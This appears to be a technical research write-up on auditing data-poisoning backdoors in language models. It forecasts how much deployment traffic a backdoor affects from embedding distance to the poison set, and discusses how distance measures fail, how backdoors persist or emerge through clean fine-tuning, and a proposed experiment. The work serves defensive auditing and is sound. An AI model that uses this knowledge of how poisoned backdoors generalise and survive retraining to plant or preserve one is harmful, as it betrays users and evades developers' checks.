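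1. Embed the suspected poison set and a random sample of deployment inputs with the same encoder.
2. Sort the deployment inputs into clusters and record each cluster's share of traffic.
3. Measure the distance from each cluster to the poison set.
4. Convert each distance into an expected attack success rate (ASR), using a curve fitted to earlier measurements.
5. Multiply each expected ASR by the cluster's share of traffic and add up the results.
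6. Measure the ASR on clusters that played no part in fitting the curve, and compare it with the forecast.

If cluster $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the traffic and lies at distance $D_i$ from the poison set, and $g$ is the curve, the forecast of coverage is

$$\hat C = \sum_i w_i\, g(D_i)$$

For a literal trigger, the auditor should remove the trigger from the poisoned texts before embedding them, so that the distance reflects only the surrounding text. The forecast is then the share of traffic on which the trigger would work if someone inserted it. A meaning-based trigger is harder to remove, so the sample should contain only inputs that already have it.

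The curve is the weakest part of the procedure. If the backdoored model already exists, the auditor can fit the curve to the model's measured ASR on some of the clusters, after subtracting a clean model's rate. Before training, the auditor can only use a curve from other backdoors, which may respond to distance quite differently.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Let $C$ be a cluster of deployment inputs and $P$ the poison set. The average pairwise distance, as in the plot by Song and colleagues, is the mean distance over all pairs of a text in $C$ and a text in $P$. The centroid and nearest-neighbour distances are

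$$D_{\text{cen}} = d(\bar e_C, \bar e_P)$$

$$D_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\min_{p \in P} d(e_x, e_p)$$

where $d$ is cosine distance and $\bar e$ is the average of a group's embeddings after scaling each one to length 1.

These can disagree badly when the poison set has more than one subject. Suppose that embeddings are arrows in a plane, and that half of the poisoned examples point towards 0° and half towards 90°:

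| Cluster | Directions of its texts | Average pairwise | Centroid | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at 45° | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| B | All at 0° | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| C | Half at 0°, half at 90° | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Cluster A is closer to the poison set than cluster B by both average and centroid distance, although B's texts match half of the poisoned examples exactly and A's match none. Cluster C has the same mix of texts as the poison set, but its average distance is 0.50 because each of its texts is far from half of the poisoned examples.

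The right distance measure depends on how the backdoor generalises. If one similar poisoned example is enough to make the backdoor work on an input, the natural measure is the distance to the nearest poisoned example. If it takes several, the auditor could average the distances to the $k$ nearest. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) used the 100 nearest training questions to study how models estimate their own accuracy. Many poison sets have fewer than 100 examples, so $k$ would often have to be smaller.

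### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor finds three clusters and uses the curve

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(d - 0.5)}}$$

which falls from nearly 1 at short distances to nearly 0 at long ones and passes 50% at a distance of 0.5. The table compares it with a simpler rule, which counts only clusters closer than 0.4 and gives them an ASR of 0.95. All the distances and traffic shares are invented.

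| Distance | Share of traffic | ASR from curve | Adds to coverage | ASR from cut-off | Adds to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.92 | 18% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.45 | 30% | 0.62 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.12 | 6% | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **43%** | | **19%** |

The two rules give nearly the same result for the closest cluster, so almost all of the difference comes from the other two clusters. Under the cut-off rule, a cluster at 0.45 counts as completely safe, but Song and colleagues did not report an average ASR for clusters above 0.4. If the ASR there could be anything from 0 to 100%, the true coverage could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The 19% is therefore a minimum, and only if the 0.95 figure applies to a new backdoor and encoder.

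The curve gives an estimate for every cluster, but it assumes a particular shape and midpoint. Moving the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the forecast to 30%, and moving it to 0.6 raises it to 57%. An auditor should report a range like this unless measurements establish the midpoint.

Using one distance for a whole cluster can also cause errors. If half of the texts in the farthest cluster were at 0.5 and half at 0.9, their average distance would still be 0.70, but the curve would give 0.50 for the first half and 0.02 for the second. The cluster's forecast would then be 0.26 instead of 0.12, and total coverage would rise to 50%. Applying the curve to each text and then averaging the results is safer, provided that the auditor also fitted the curve to individual texts.

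### What five successes can establish

Measured ASRs are uncertain when clusters are small. Suppose the backdoor works on all five test inputs from a cluster. If the true ASR is $p$, the probability of this is $p^5$. A standard 95% confidence interval includes every value of $p$ for which that probability is at least 2.5%, so its lower limit is $0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$. The true ASR could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 100%.

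Five is a realistic number of tests, since the Fake News clusters in Song and colleagues' study averaged about five test sentences each. Raising the lower limit above 90% would take 36 successes in a row. The Wilson interval, another common method, gives a range of 57% to 100% for five successes out of five. Both methods assume independent tests, so five near-copies of the same post provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

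### Why the auditor should hold out whole clusters

A threshold chosen from small samples looks better than it is. Suppose the true ASR is 80% at every distance, so distance has no effect. An auditor tests five inputs in each cluster, lists the clusters from nearest to farthest, and puts the threshold just before the first cluster with a failure. The measured ASR below the threshold is then 100% by construction. On new clusters, the ASR would be about 80% on both sides of the threshold.

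Testing the threshold on new texts from the same clusters would only partly solve this. Those texts share a subject and often much of their wording with the ones used to choose the threshold, so the test wouldn't show whether the threshold works on other subjects. The auditor should set aside entire clusters for testing. If a text can belong to several clusters, as in Song and colleagues' data, it must not be used both to choose the threshold and to test it.

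Environmental researchers have a similar problem when they make maps, because they often have many field samples from a few places and none from others. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, predicted the number of plant species across South America from such data. Random test splits gave much better scores than splits that held out distant groups of samples, because random test points lay very close to the training points. Their method chooses the held-out groups so that the distances from test points to training points match the distances from the locations being mapped to the training points. For a backdoor forecast, the held-out clusters should be about as far from the clusters used to fit the curve as the untested deployment clusters are.

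*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) also proposes a limit beyond which a measured error rate should no longer count as reliable. The method divides a new point's distance to its nearest training point by the average distance between training points, then compares this ratio with the same ratio for the training points, measured across the test splits. In 972 simulations, the measured error held on average for new points whose ratio was below the 95th percentile of the training ratios, but was considerably higher beyond it. The later version of the method sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for spatial models.

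This kind of limit marks the distance beyond which the success rate is unknown, whereas the 0.4 cut-off marks the distance beyond which the attack is predicted to fail. Suppose that the auditor in the worked example has measured no clusters resembling the one at 0.70. The curve's 12% for that cluster is then a guess, and the forecast should be 37% from the two nearer clusters plus an unknown amount of up to 50%.

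### Checking calibration

A forecast is well calibrated if the backdoor works on about 60% of the inputs given a 60% probability, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the auditor can group held-out clusters by forecast and compare each group's average forecast with its measured ASR. If clusters with forecasts near 60% have a measured ASR of 45%, the curve is too high in that range. The confidence intervals should allow for differences between clusters, because 200 texts from two clusters provide less information about new clusters than 200 texts from twenty.

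In the worked example, a forecast of 43% for every input would be well calibrated overall but wouldn't help the auditor tell the clusters apart. The Brier score, which penalizes this, is the average of $(\hat p - y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the forecast for an input and $y$ is 1 if the backdoor works and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the curve is correct, its expected score is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. A distance-based forecast that doesn't score better than a constant one on held-out clusters has no practical value.

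### What theory can guarantee

Researchers have worked for much longer on a related problem, predicting how accurate a model will be on a new kind of data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on a classifier's error. Leaving out a term for the limited sample size, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

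Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of classifier $h$ on the original and new domains. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the same type can differ across the two domains. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of that type can achieve on both domains. If no classifier does well on both, a small divergence does not guarantee low error on the new domain.

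The bound can be adapted to backdoors. Let both domains contain only triggered texts, and count each failure to show the planted behaviour as an error. A classifier that always shows the behaviour then makes no errors on either domain, so $\lambda$ is zero if the theory's class of classifiers includes it. This leaves

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T \ge \mathrm{ASR}_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$$

Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a separate classifier to tell the two domains apart. If its average error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1 - 2e)$. Suppose the ASR is 95% on texts like the poison set. If the separating classifier is wrong 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.4 and the ASR on the new texts should be at least 75%. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.6 and the minimum falls to 15%.

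A classifier could probably separate film reviews from restaurant reviews almost perfectly, so the bound would guarantee nothing, even if "cf" worked on every restaurant review. The classifier-based estimate can also be lower than the divergence the theorem requires, so the calculated minimum ASR isn't a strict guarantee. The bound is even less useful for showing that a cluster is safe, because a low minimum is compatible with an ASR of 100%.

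Ben-David and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Amazon reviews from more distant product categories made more errors on clothing reviews. They warn that their calculated curves are not numerical estimates of the true error, so an auditor who wants an expected ASR still has to fit a curve to data.

### How well distance predicts ordinary accuracy

The choice of distance measure strongly affects the forecast. *Domain Divergences* (2020) tested 12 measures on three language tasks, training a small model on one domain and testing it on others. Cosine distance had correlations of only 0.02, 0.22 and −0.01 with the drop in performance. A measure that uses a classifier to separate the domains, as in Ben-David and colleagues' work, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.54. On sentiment, the best measure compared word frequencies and had a correlation of 0.72. Song and colleagues' −0.91 is also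 based on cosine distance, so an auditor should compare that measure with alternatives, including simple word counts.

Results from other settings vary just as widely. In *TabMF* (2026), the distance between embeddings of whole data tables had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the loss of accuracy, but across only nine tasks. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on output from different language models. All three embedding distances correlated negatively with the drop in performance, the opposite of what the researchers expected. *UDALM* (2021) compared ways of adapting BERT to new domains and found no correlation between accuracy and the remaining distance between domains.

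Some recent tests on larger language models are more encouraging. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) took Wikipedia passages that people had edited over time and measured each one's highest similarity to the version in a model's training data. It grouped the similarities into ten bins and calculated accuracy and a Wilson interval for each. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 71.1% in the most similar bin to 12.5% in the least similar. The correlation between similarity and accuracy averaged 0.68 across models and datasets, but the relationship was much weaker for questions that required combining several passages.

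Two of Wu and colleagues' checks would also suit a backdoor audit. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the passage, just as an auditor should subtract the rate at which a clean model shows the planted behaviour. They also had people answer the questions and found no consistent drop in their accuracy, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable. An auditor could likewise check that the planted behaviour still makes sense in distant clusters.

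Yax and colleagues' experiment is closer to a backdoor because it concerns a behaviour that fine-tuning had added. They trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy. On questions near the training questions, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy. On more distant questions, they followed how consistently a model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right. The correlation between distance and this change was 0.49 across individual questions, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Averaging over groups usually strengthens a correlation, so a curve can predict cluster averages well but still be unreliable for single inputs.

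The kind of shift also matters. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained models on real chatbot requests and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score on which 1 means that two collections are alike. A judge model then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on matching requests:

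| What changed | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Requests from other user groups were slightly more similar to the training data than later requests were, but the models lost about twice as often on them. Similarity did track performance as the time gap grew. A curve fitted to one kind of shift may therefore work for that kind but fail for another, so an auditor should not use a curve fitted to changes of subject to forecast coverage in a new language.

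Forecasting could be easier for backdoors than for ordinary tasks because the desired output is often the same for every triggered input, so the difficulty of a question matters less. It could also be harder because the slope of the curve should depend on the trigger and the clean data. The methods for fitting and checking a curve carry over from ordinary tasks to attack success rate (ASR), but the numerical results do not.

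Some of what affects the ASR may not appear in the embeddings. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into observable and unobservable parts and points out that standard corrections deal only with the observable part. It calculates how bad performance could be for a given strength of the unobservable part. An auditor could likewise report how much coverage would change if an unmeasured difference shifted the curve.

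### Using the forecast to choose test inputs

If the auditor can run the backdoored model and knows the trigger, measuring the ASR on a random sample of traffic is more trustworthy than any forecast. The forecast can still make those tests more informative. Let $y_j$ be the result of test $j$, again 1 or 0, and $D_j$ the distance of that input. A corrected estimate from $n$ random tests is

$$\hat C_{\text{corrected}} = \hat C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - g(D_j)\bigr)$$

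For example, if the backdoor works on 50% of the tested inputs and the curve predicted an average of 41% for them, the correction adds 9 points to the forecast of 43%, for an estimate of 52%. If the auditor fitted the curve to other data, the correction removes the curve's average error even when the curve has the wrong shape. If the curve is right, the forecast also reduces the margin of error. With 100 random tests in the worked example, the margin is about ±7 points, compared with ±10 for the tests alone. Getting the same precision without the forecast would take about 180 tests.

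Moving tests towards clusters with uncertain forecasts helps little. Dividing 100 tests among the three clusters in proportion to traffic gives 20, 30 and 50. The best division is about 15, 40 and 45, which narrows the margin by only about 0.2 points.

A better use of extra tests is to look for large errors in the curve, especially in distant clusters with a lot of traffic. The cluster at 0.70 receives half of the traffic, so if its ASR were 60% instead of 12%, coverage would be 67%. Ten tests there would probably reveal the error, since at least three would succeed about 99% of the time at an ASR of 60%, but only 11% of the time at 12%. The auditor should keep these targeted tests separate from the random ones, because inputs chosen for their distance don't represent the traffic as a whole.

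## When does a forecast from embedding distance fail?

A forecast can be wrong even when an auditor follows every step of the procedure. The encoder may miss a difference that the victim model responds to, or a cluster's average may hide two very different groups of texts. Something other than distance may have produced the original correlation, or the developer may train the model again after the forecast. Most of the evidence concerns the encoder, and nearly all of it comes from research on embeddings rather than on backdoors.

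### Claims and their denials

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is the claim that a certain vaccine cures COVID-19. A fact-checker's post saying the vaccine does not cure COVID-19 has almost the same wording but the opposite meaning. If the encoder places the two posts close together, the auditor will forecast the same attack success rate (ASR) for both, even if the backdoor works on only one.

Many encoders place a sentence and its negation close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight placed the sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. With one encoder, the negation was at a cosine distance of 0.06 and the paraphrase at 0.18. On a larger set of sentences with close paraphrases, however, eight encoders put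 the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases on average. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences that differ by two words. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

A deployed safety check had the same weakness. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a component that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine distance exceeds 0.4, also the cutoff that Song and colleagues suggested for backdoors. It raised no alarm for any of the 15 faithful rewrites or the 56 that changed the meaning. One of the 56 changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients into one to administer it, at a distance of only 0.04.

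Embeddings may still contain information about negation despite these results, because comparing reversed instructions with restated ones doesn't separate meaning from wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's data, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and full restatements had about 0.06.

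To separate meaning from word overlap, Frias built 80 sentence pairs, balancing overlap between pairs that agreed and pairs that didn't. The score was the probability that an encoder rates a random agreeing pair as more similar than a random disagreeing one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the natural pattern of wording, the score was 0 in 13 of 18 tests. With balanced wording, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap. The samples are small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, but the results suggest that the choice of encoder matters a lot.

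The encoder used for a backdoor forecast needs to match the victim model, even where both misrepresent meaning. Cao cites earlier findings that BERT is largely insensitive to the word "not". A BERT victim might therefore show the planted behaviour on both a claim and its denial, and an encoder with the same insensitivity would forecast this correctly.

The correlation of −0.91 provides no evidence about whether the forecast works for clusters that contain both a false claim and its corrections. Song and colleagues only targeted clusters in which every sentence had the same label, and a cluster of this kind would normally have had both labels.

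### Information that cosine distance leaves out

An embedding can contain the relevant information without cosine distance showing it, because cosine distance gives no extra weight to the dimensions that matter for a particular question. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 1,000 examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders on a difficult three-choice test from 59% to 75%. Weights learned from simpler negations raised it by only about two points on the same test, so learned weights may not carry over to new kinds of text.

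*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) fits a regression to the differences between embeddings of measurement expressions and finds that the larger models in one family may represent the measurements better than their cosine similarities indicate. This fits the result from Muhamed and colleagues, whose regression on embeddings ranked poison sets well although raw similarity was a poor guide. An auditor with enough measured ASRs could fit a weighted distance in the same way.

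### Why 0.4 has no fixed meaning

The scale of cosine distance depends on how the encoder was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple type of recommender system, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

Suppose two films have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so their cosine distance is 0.2. If we divide the first number in every film's embedding by 3 and multiply the first number in every user's embedding by 3, all the dot products stay the same, so the system makes the same predictions. But the films are now at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their distance is 1. With a cutoff of 0.4, they would count as close in the first version and far apart in the second.

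Whether this can happen depends on the training objective. Steck and colleagues analysed two common ways of penalising large numbers during training. One leaves the scaling free. The other allows only one solution, but they found no guarantee that it gives the most meaningful similarities. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar problems in deep networks.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with one measure and then comparing embeddings with another. Keeping every embedding at length 1 during training, as many text encoders do, prevents individual numbers from being rescaled in this way. This answers the objection for those encoders, but it doesn't help an auditor who takes embeddings from inside a victim model trained without that constraint. Bouhsine agrees that scaling embeddings to length 1 after training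 is too late.

Even encoders that avoid this problem don't share a scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings. But pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

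A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a similarity of 0.6. According to Cao, E5 encoders give similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people rated as very dissimilar. With an E5 encoder, the 0.4 rule would predict a successful attack on almost any text. Song and colleagues don't name the encoder they used, so readers can't safely apply the rule.

Repeating the study with a different encoder could reproduce the correlation but not the cutoff. Suppose three clusters lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with one encoder, and a second encoder gives distances a quarter as large, 0.05, 0.125 and 0.2. Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change their correlation with ASR. But a cutoff of 0.4 separates the nearest cluster from the others only with the first encoder. The equivalent cutoff with the second is 0.1.

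Tacheny reduced these differences by fitting a separate curve for each encoder that converts its similarities into human ratings. Before the conversion, of the pairs that an encoder scored above 0.8, people also rated 29% to 73% at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. After the conversion, the range was 79% to 86%. The converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had different instructions, although the encoders still largely agreed with one another.

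No such conversion can remove disagreements between encoders about which of two sentence pairs is more similar. Any two of the six encoders gave opposite answers in 8% to 15% of these comparisons. For a backdoor, fitting each encoder's curve to measured attack success rates would also make more sense than fitting it to human ratings, since the victim model may not respond alike to sentences that people consider similar.

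### When an average hides a split cluster

Two clusters can have the same average distance from the poison set and very different ASRs. Suppose every text in cluster A is 0.4 from the nearest poisoned example, while half of the texts in cluster B are at 0.1 and half at 0.7. The average is 0.4 in both clusters. The table shows the ASR under three assumptions about how the backdoor responds to distance. The third assumption is the smooth curve from the worked example of a forecast, which gives an ASR of 50% at a distance of 0.5.

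| Cluster | Distances | Average | ASR if it works only below 0.3 | ASR if it works only below 0.5 | ASR from the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| B | Half at 0.1, half at 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 55% |

You can't even tell from the average distance which cluster is more exposed. With the smooth curve, B's 55% is also an average of two very different ASRs, 98% for the near half and 12% for the far half. If the near half consists of posts about a vaccine's safety and the far half of posts about the manufacturer's share price, an auditor would want to know that the attack succeeds on 98% of the safety posts.

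The direction of the error depends on the shape of the curve. For a small spread of distances with variance $\sigma^2$ around an average $\bar d$,

$$\text{average ASR} \approx g(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\bar d)\,\sigma^2$$

where $g''$ describes how the curve $g$ bends. The smooth curve bends downwards at distances below 0.5 and upwards above it. Using the average distance therefore makes the forecast too high for a varied cluster near the poison set and too low for a varied cluster far from it.

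The Hurricane Matthew cluster in Song and colleagues' study could be split this way. The attack on BERT failed on 59 of the cluster's 364 test sentences, and listing the ASR by subtopic would show whether those failures are scattered at random or make up most of one subtopic. Forecasting for individual texts avoids the averaging problem, and it may be the only option for collections such as SST-2, where the researchers could not form useful clusters.

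### Other causes that distance may stand in for

Distance and ASR can be correlated even if distance has no effect. Suppose ASR depends only on the number of poisoned examples, and is 60% with 10 examples and 95% with 50. Three of four tight clusters have 50 examples, but only one of four loose clusters does, and the rest have 10. The average ASR is then about 86% for the tight clusters and 69% for the loose ones.

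| Poisoned examples | ASR in tight clusters (distance 0.2) | ASR in loose clusters (distance 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| Average over clusters | 86% | 69% |

The averages differ by about 17 points, although tight and loose clusters with the same number of examples have identical ASRs. More generally, suppose that the ASR of a cluster is

$$A = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma Z$$

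where $D$ is distance and $Z$ is the other cause. Fitting a straight line to $A$ and $D$ alone gives a slope of

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 0, each additional poisoned example adds 0.875 points, and the average number of poisoned examples falls by 50 per unit of distance. The slope is therefore about −44 points per unit of distance, all of it due to the number of poisoned examples.

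It's unclear whether the number of examples inflated the correlation in Song and colleagues' study. They report that repeating the poisoned sentences raised the ASR significantly, so the amount of poisoned text mattered. But their largest cluster, on the hurricane, also covers a wide range of subjects. If large clusters tend to be more spread out, the extra examples would have weakened the correlation instead. A table of each cluster's size, average distance and ASR would settle this.

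Near-duplicates are a more likely source of a misleading trend. When many people post almost the same sentence, a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. The copies lower the cluster's average distance, and the model can get them right just by memorizing the wording. A forecast based on such clusters would be too optimistic for new posts that make the same claim in different words. Researchers could check this by removing every test sentence with a near-copy in the poison set and recalculating the correlation.

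Some labels may also be easier to reverse than others, and there is indirect evidence of this in Song and colleagues' results. When they attacked GPT-2 on the Misinformation data without their first training stage, the ASR was 92.05% over all target sentences, but the average of the rates for the two labels was 72.11%. If both figures are right, the ASR was at least 92% for one label and at most 52% for the other. The gap was apparently much smaller with the full attack. For BERT on Fake News, for example, the same calculation gives a difference of at least seven points. If the clusters with the easier label were also tighter, the label's effect would look like an effect of distance in the plot.

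A hidden cause, such as word overlap, can even reverse a result. Frias first found that reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The study was about hidden causes like this one, but the first result was still briefly one of its main claims.

### Further training after the forecast

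A forecast applies to the model as it was when measured, but developers often train a model further before or after releasing it. Clean training weakens some backdoors much more than others. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut the ASR of a plain backdoor to 0% in one small model and to less than 5% in another. But in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model partly survived clean fine-tuning. Further clean training weakened it more, but training for longer on the same data did not eliminate it.

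If clean training weakened a backdoor equally on all inputs, the auditor could simply scale the forecast down. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) describes the loss as a proportional fall in ASR with each clean update. With an initial ASR of $A_0$ and a constant factor $r$, the ASR after $n$ updates is

$$A_n = A_0\,r^n$$

The factor by which each update multiplies the ASR may differ between clusters, however. Suppose the ASR starts at 90% in a near cluster and 60% in a far one, and the factor is 0.99 in the near cluster and 0.995 in the far one. After 100 updates, the ASR is 33% in the near cluster and 36% in the far one, so the forecast's ranking is now wrong. This could happen if the clean data mostly resembled the near cluster and corrected the model's behaviour there first. An auditor who knows what the later training data contain could measure each cluster's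 distance to those data as well as to the poison set.

There is some evidence that the order of backdoors by ASR can reverse in this way, although it compares different backdoors rather than different clusters. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model using several mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All the versions had an ASR of nearly 100% before further clean training, which then lowered it at different rates. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They had only three cases and draw no general conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

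Clean training can also make a backdoor more effective. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the web text used to train models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out computer tasks. The attack success rate was low after the first phase because the models had not learned the conversation format used in deployment. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught them the format. In the largest model, with one of the two triggers tested, at least one of 32 attempts then succeeded on 92.0% of prompts. After two more stages of clean training, the rate was 91.3% and then 92.7%.

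A forecast fitted before the clean fine-tuning would have been much too low afterward. Neither the poisoned text nor the deployment prompts had changed, so the distance between their embeddings from an independent encoder would have stayed the same. The auditor therefore needs to remeasure at least a sample of attack success rates after every substantial round of training.

### Does a forecast need a cause?

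Distance-based forecasts can be useful without identifying a cause, which is the best argument for them. An auditor who wants to know how much traffic a backdoor affects only needs the forecast to be accurate on new clusters. If near-duplicates make the attack work, and tight clusters usually contain more of them, distance will still identify the vulnerable clusters. Distance may also be much easier to measure than the real cause.

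This is a good argument as long as the new clusters resemble the old ones in the relevant way. Frias tried to repair the faulty safety check by adding word overlap to cosine similarity. The repaired check's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 75% on one set of texts but 53%, close to guessing, on a second set written separately. Faithful rewrites in the second set had a much wider range of word overlap, so the relationship the repair depended on no longer held. A backdoor forecast could fail in the same way if it were fitted to copied social media posts and then used to predict results for original customer emails.

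The argument is weaker when someone uses the forecast to choose or change the data. Muhamed and colleagues found this with TRAK, the influence score they used to rank poisoned examples. When they expanded the candidate pool from 900 to 50,000 examples, the best available scores rose, but the ASR of the selected sets fell from 36% to 16%. Selecting the highest-scoring examples had favoured those whose effect TRAK overestimated. Any imperfect predictor can have this problem, including embedding distance.

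A developer deciding how to protect a group of users also can't learn from an accurate forecast whether closeness to their requests makes the backdoor work. If it does, deleting the closest poisoned examples would help, but if the cause is the total number of poisoned examples, deleting the same number from anywhere would help just as much.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring how a backdoored model responds to texts at many chosen distances. Researchers would train two models, one with a literal trigger and one with a meaning-based trigger, from the same starting model and with the same clean data and number of distinct poisoned examples. The planted behaviour should be harmless and something a clean model would almost never do, such as giving a made-up label. Researchers would not train either model further until the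 main tests were complete.

The test texts would range from close matches to the poison set to unrelated subjects. Texts at every distance would have similar lengths and ordinary difficulty. Each range of distances would include both tight and loose clusters, so that tightness no longer correlated with distance from the poison set. The researchers would test near-copies of poisoned examples separately. For the meaning-based trigger, they would also include paraphrases and denials with the same word overlap, as Frias did.

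To test whether similarity *among* the poisoned examples matters, they would train a second version of each model on a more varied poison set of the same size. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the original correlation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the poison set | Within each model, ASR falls as distance grows, probably more steeply for the meaning-based trigger |
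| Similarity among the poisoned examples | Distance has little effect within a model, but the tighter poison set gives a higher ASR overall |
| Near-duplicates | ASR is high on near-copies and roughly the same at all other distances |
| Number of poisoned examples or easier labels | The trend disappears, because the experiment holds both constant |

The researchers would measure the same texts with several encoders, including one from the E5 family and one of the stronger encoders in Frias's test, and with a simple measure of word overlap. If paraphrases and denials have the same distance under one encoder but different ASRs, that encoder is missing something the victim model uses. The researchers should not use only one of these encoders to pick the test texts, since that would give it an unfair advantage.

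Researchers would choose a cutoff for each encoder using a separate pilot model and publish it before running the main tests. They would also test an unadjusted cutoff of 0.4. Each cutoff would have to predict the results on new clusters better than a constant forecast. They would need to repeat the whole experiment with several poison sets and training runs, because poison sets of the same size can differ widely in strength.

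Finally, the researchers would fine-tune copies of the models on clean data that resembled only some of the test clusters. They would then retest the same texts to see whether the backdoor weakened most on those closest to the clean data, and whether the original distances still predicted where it worked.
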